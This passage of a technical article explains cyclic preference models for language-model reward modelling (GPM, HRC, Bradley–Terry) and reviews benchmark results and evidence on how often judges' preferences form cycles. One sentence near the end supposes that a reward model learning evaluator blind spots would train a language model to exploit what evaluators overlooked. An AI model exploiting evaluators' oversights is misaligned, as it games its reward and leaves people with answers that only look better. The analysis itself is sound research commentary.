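Rock's score against scissors is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. The other two wins also score 0.866, the sine of 120°. The logistic function converts this score into a 70% chance of winning, and multiplying all the scores by 10 raises that chance to 99.98%.

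A plane can also hold an ordinary ranking. If the second number in every vector is 1, the score is *a* − *c*, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, proved that the results in a single plane form either an order or a cycle that runs through all the items. The items form a cycle if the origin is inside the smallest convex shape that contains the tips of all the vectors, and an order if it is outside.

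A vector model can predict better than a ranking score even when the data contain no cycles. When the items form an order, each has a strength and a consistency, and the score for a pair is the difference between their strengths multiplied by both consistencies. In Xing's example, the Bradley–Terry fit wrongly puts B above A. Giving A, B and C strengths of 2, 1 and 0 and consistencies of 0.2, 2 and 1 reproduces the log-odds exactly: 0.2 × 2 × 1 = 0.4 for A over B, 0.2 × 1 × 2 = 0.4 for A over C, and 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 for B over C.

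### Adding an overall winner

No fourth arrow can represent an item that beats rock, paper and scissors. All three would have to lie within the 180° anticlockwise from it, but three arrows spaced 120° apart don't fit into a half circle. The three vectors also add up to zero, so any new item's scores against them add up to zero and can't all be positive. At 90° and length 1, for example, the new item beats scissors and paper by 0.5 each and loses to rock by 1. A longer arrow increases the wins and the loss in the same proportion.

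*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, by Huang and colleagues, gives a construction that solves the problem with a second plane. The first plane holds the cycle, and the winner's arrow there has length zero. In the second plane, the three cycle items have the same arrow, so they tie with one another, and the winner's arrow is at a right angle to theirs. The winner then beats each of them by 1 without changing the cycle.

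### Predicting pairs that nobody has compared

Suppose we also train on stone, which beats scissors and loses to paper, and card, which beats rock and loses to scissors. The training data has no comparison between card and stone. If the new wins also score 0.866 and the first three vectors stay fixed, stone's two results determine its two coordinates as (1, 0), which is rock's vector. Card gets paper's vector in the same way. The model then predicts that card beats stone by 0.866, just as paper beats rock.

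Cheng and Lippl's network has no pair signal for card and stone, so it compares their ranking scores. After training on the seven results with α = 0.2 and no regularisation, stone scores 0.098 and card scores −0.098, so the network favours stone. Stone's only loss is to paper, which has a winning record, and card's only win is over rock, which has a losing record.

Bertrand and colleagues tested predictions of this kind by hiding 20% of the match-ups in artificial games. In a purely cyclic game, a model with one plane predicted the hidden win probabilities with a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. Elo, the chess rating system that gives each player one score, had an error of 28 points. In an equal mixture of a ranking and a cycle, the error was 19 points for Elo, 18 for one plane and 5 for two planes.

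Pair memory can store any set of trained results, but shared vectors may have too few planes to do so. Reproducing every possible set of pair scores can take one plane for every two items, or 4 planes for nine items and 50 for 100. With 50 planes, the vectors of 100 items contain 10,000 numbers, more than the 4,950 pairs they describe. Shared vectors are useful when the cycles follow a pattern simple enough for a few planes to represent.

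### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues used this design in their General Preference Model (GPM), which learned all four of their cyclic data sets perfectly. A language model reads a prompt and an answer, and an added layer turns its final internal state into a vector for the answer. The GPM then scales this vector to length 1. The network can therefore assign a vector to an answer that nobody has compared with another. Another layer reads only the prompt and sets the weight of each plane.

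To compare every pair among 100 answers, the GPM processes each answer once. A model that takes two answers together has to process all 4,950 pairs, and its result can depend on which answer comes first. The GPM's score is skew-symmetric, so its preference between two answers does not depend on their order.

Zhang and colleagues also reported gains on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models favour the better answer. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best GPM scored 82.29%, compared with 74.85% for the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues later trained the same kinds of model.

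| RewardBench average, Gemma 2B | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 74.85 | 79.76 |
| GPM, one plane | 80.33 | 80.99 |
| GPM, two planes | 80.43 | 80.79 |

The GPM results barely changed, but the Bradley–Terry score rose by almost five points, so most of the GPM's original advantage seems to have come from a weak baseline. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the GPM's lead was 1.34 points in the first study and 0.68 in the second.

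### Adding a ranking score to the cyclic term

Huang and colleagues' Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) gives each answer a ranking score as well as a vector:

*s*(*i*, *j*) = *r*(*i*) − *r*(*j*) + cyclic score.

This resembles the output of Cheng and Lippl's network, but with a shared cyclic term in place of the pair signals. An overall winner no longer needs its own plane. For example, if the winner's ranking score is 2, every other item's ranking score is 0, and the cyclic score stays between −1 and 1, the winner beats every other item by at least 1.

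Huang and colleagues argue that the GPM can't guarantee this result because, for any fixed number of planes, some cycle leaves no room for a winner. Their proof gives the cycle's items the same angles in every plane, which recreates the single-plane problem. But the same cycle fits in one plane, leaving a second free for the winner, as in their own construction. The proof therefore shows only that some arrangements of the GPM's vectors leave no room for a winner. More complicated sets of results can still use up all the planes.

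The HRC is a special case of the GPM, since a ranking score is equivalent to a plane in which one coordinate is constant. A GPM with two planes can therefore predict every winner that an HRC with one cyclic plane can. This holds even when the vectors are scaled to length 1, because scaling changes the size of the scores but not their signs. Any advantage of the HRC over a GPM with two planes must come from how easily training finds the ranking.

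Huang and colleagues tested this on prompts with four answers, each rated on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. Three answers formed a cycle, with a different criterion deciding each pair, and the fourth beat all three on every criterion used. Each prompt therefore had six pairs, three that included the winner and three in the cycle. Accuracy rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned the winner, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The HRC learned the winner sooner than a GPM with two planes and ended with higher accuracy. A GPM with one plane failed to learn the cycle, as expected from its geometry, which lets it get at most five of the six pairs right.

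### The gains on RewardBench 2

The synthetic data contain exactly the structure that the HRC assumes. Huang and colleagues used RewardBench 2 to see whether the model also helps with ordinary preferences. This benchmark mostly asks a reward model to pick the best of four answers. The table shows the average over six domains.

| Model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
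| GPM, one plane | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| GPM, two planes | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| HRC, one plane | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| HRC, two planes | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The best HRC scored higher than the best alternative by 1.23 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. Most of the gain came from questions about factual accuracy and from the Focus domain. In mathematics, the best HRC scored lower than the same alternative, by 2.7 points with Gemma and 4.4 with Llama.

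These differences are small for a test of this size. Judging from the scores, the domains have between 102 and 495 questions, so each average has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The differences between models are probably more precise, because all the models answer the same questions, but the tables don't show the spread over repeated training runs. Huang and colleagues emphasise the Ties domain, where several answers are equally correct. The HRC leads the best alternative there by 0.98 points with each language model, or one question out of 102.

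The researchers removed the HRC's prompt-dependent weight, its limit on ranking scores or its fixed vector length, one at a time, from each of four models. The average fell in nine of the twelve cases and rose in three. The highest Llama score, 71.25, came from a model with two planes and no fixed vector length.

The cyclic term may also contain part of the ranking. An item's average cyclic score against all the others equals its score against their average vector. This is zero for every item only if the average vector is zero, as Huang and colleagues' theory requires. In their trained Gemma model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), with length 0.53, while each individual vector has length 1. An answer with the vector (−1, 0) would therefore beat the average answer by 0.51 before weighting. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the term may capture some transitive signal. Subtracting the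 average from every vector, and moving what this removes from the cyclic term into the ranking scores, would separate the two parts without changing any prediction.

A model can pick the best of four answers perfectly with one ranking score, so a higher result on the benchmark doesn't show that the model has learned a cycle either. The extra numbers may improve the result in the same way as the consistencies in Xing's example, or the fixed vector length may make training more stable.

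### Using the cyclic term to train language models

The results are also mixed when these reward models are used to train a language model. Zhang and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. After three rounds of training, language models trained with the GPM had higher win rates than those trained with the Bradley–Terry model in all four comparisons, but lower win rates in all four after correction for answer length. Training with the GPM also produced longer answers, which in one case averaged 3,249 tokens (units of text), compared with 1,969 for Bradley–Terry.

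In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the HRC raised the length-corrected win rate from 40.08% to 43.00% with the Gemma reward model, but only from 40.56% to 40.62% with the Llama one. Changing the weights of the ranking and cyclic parts over successive rounds raised these results to 44.75% and 41.90%. In round *t*, this schedule multiplies the ranking part by 1 + 1/√*t* and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√*t*, so the cyclic part has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. The opposite schedule, which starts with only the cyclic part, reached 38.66% with Llama, below the Bradley–Terry result. The schedules also change the overall size of the scores, but these results suggest that the ranking part contributes most of the benefit.

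Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, found a much larger benefit by keeping the GPM's planes separate. Their method scores each answer in each of three planes, puts the scores on a common scale and combines them. It also reduces the weight of a plane that starts to dominate training. The length-corrected win rate reached 56.51%, compared with 41.92% for a similar method with a Bradley–Terry reward. The planes roughly separated qualities such as factual accuracy and fluency. This gain is not evidence that people's preferences are cyclic, because the method changes both the reward and the training procedure, and keeping several qualities separate can help even without cycles.

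### How often do judgements form cycles?

A real cycle in preferences would change what a language model should learn. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A equally strongly, no answer is best. The only strategy that can't be beaten on average is to give each answer a third of the time, because any other strategy played against it wins no more often than it loses. Zhang et al. and Huang et al. both train towards this kind of strategy, called an equilibrium. With a ranking score, a small imbalance in the data could make one answer look best and lead the language model to give it every time.

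*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested model judges on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. With three answers, picking the winner of each pair at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. These are older models, and rates may differ for other judges and question types.

Noise alone can produce rates this high. Suppose a judge has a consistent order for three answers but picks the wrong winner with probability *e* in each comparison, independently of the others. The probability of a cycle is

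*e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*).

If the judge repeats a comparison, the two choices differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). The expected cycle rate is therefore half the rate at which repeated choices disagree. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who repeated 75 comparisons between two answers favoured the same side 68% of the time. A disagreement rate of 32% would produce cycles in 16% of triples even if everyone had a consistent order. This estimate is rough because people make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

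A cycle rate is therefore hard to interpret without repeated comparisons. The order in which a judge sees the answers can also affect its choices, so *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) varied that order when testing Llama 3 judges for cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) suggests that model judges are most likely to form cycles when answers are almost equally good or have different strengths, such as when one is more rigorous and another more vivid. Noise affects near-ties most, but a trade-off between strengths could produce a cycle that persists when the judge repeats the comparisons.

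### Pooled groups and limited attention

Pooling people's preferences can create a cycle even when each person has a consistent order, as with the three flats. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, derived bounds on how often this happens. In the simplest case, three people rank three answers at random, and 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. More answers create more opportunities for a cycle, while agreement between people makes cycles rarer. Dong and colleagues also simulated groups that each followed a Bradley–Terry model, and no single score could fit the pooled preferences.

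*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for language models. A model may switch between coherent orders, so its combined choices look cyclic. If so, developers would learn more from identifying the separate orders than from a cyclic term, which describes only the mixture. For human votes, developers could predict each group's preferences separately.

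Strong cycles could rule out pooling as the explanation. Pooling choices from people who each rank the items consistently can't produce a three-item loop in which every win rate is above two thirds, even if those people make independent mistakes. The same limit applies to random scores. A weaker loop could come from pooling or from people whose own preferences are cyclic.

Uneven attention can also create a cyclic part. In Xing's model, the log-odds equal the true difference in quality multiplied by the attention that a comparison receives, plus any default tendency, such as favouring confident answers. Suppose A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. If attention is 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C, the log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, as in the earlier example. The votes then have a cyclic part although the true qualities form a ranking. Uneven attention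 alone never changes which item in a pair is favoured, but a default tendency of more than 0.4 in C's favour would make C beat A, creating a cycle. A reward model that learned this cycle would predict the votes well but train the language model to exploit what the evaluators overlooked.

The excess cyclic part Xing found in Chatbot Arena votes remained significant when the minimum number of votes per pair was changed from 100 to 50 or 200. Giving each model a single score lost only about 0.0013 bits per vote after correction for noise. The estimated excess was largest for coding questions, where judging an answer may take more attention.

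### Real games and the case for restraint

Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues cite Bertrand and colleagues on the failure of Bradley–Terry models to capture cycles. But Bertrand and colleagues also analysed 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million StarCraft II games, and found that both games are largely transitive. When they kept only pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the main plane put all the players in order. StarCraft was less clearly transitive, even with more than 200 games per pair. Smaller cycles could remain outside the main plane. The StarCraft data also combined games that a player played with different factions, which could hide cycles between factions.

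In the same study, adding cyclic terms where they weren't needed made predictions worse. On games with random results, models with more parameters predicted hidden match-ups less accurately because they fitted the noise. The vector model improved most over Elo on games that experts consider cyclic, such as simplified poker.

Developers of training data sometimes treat cycles as errors instead. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to comparisons that form a cycle and contradict a trusted reward model. If that model gives each answer a single score, its scores must contradict at least one result in every cycle, so this filter could remove real cycles along with mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also suggests using the filtered data to train models that can represent cycles.

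Okahara and colleagues assume at first that each cyclic component is close to zero, but their statistical model allows it to be large where the data strongly support it. The model also gives the uncertainty in each component. A reward model could apply a similar penalty to its cyclic term, which would favour a ranking when there are few comparisons and still allow a cycle that appears consistently in repeated comparisons.
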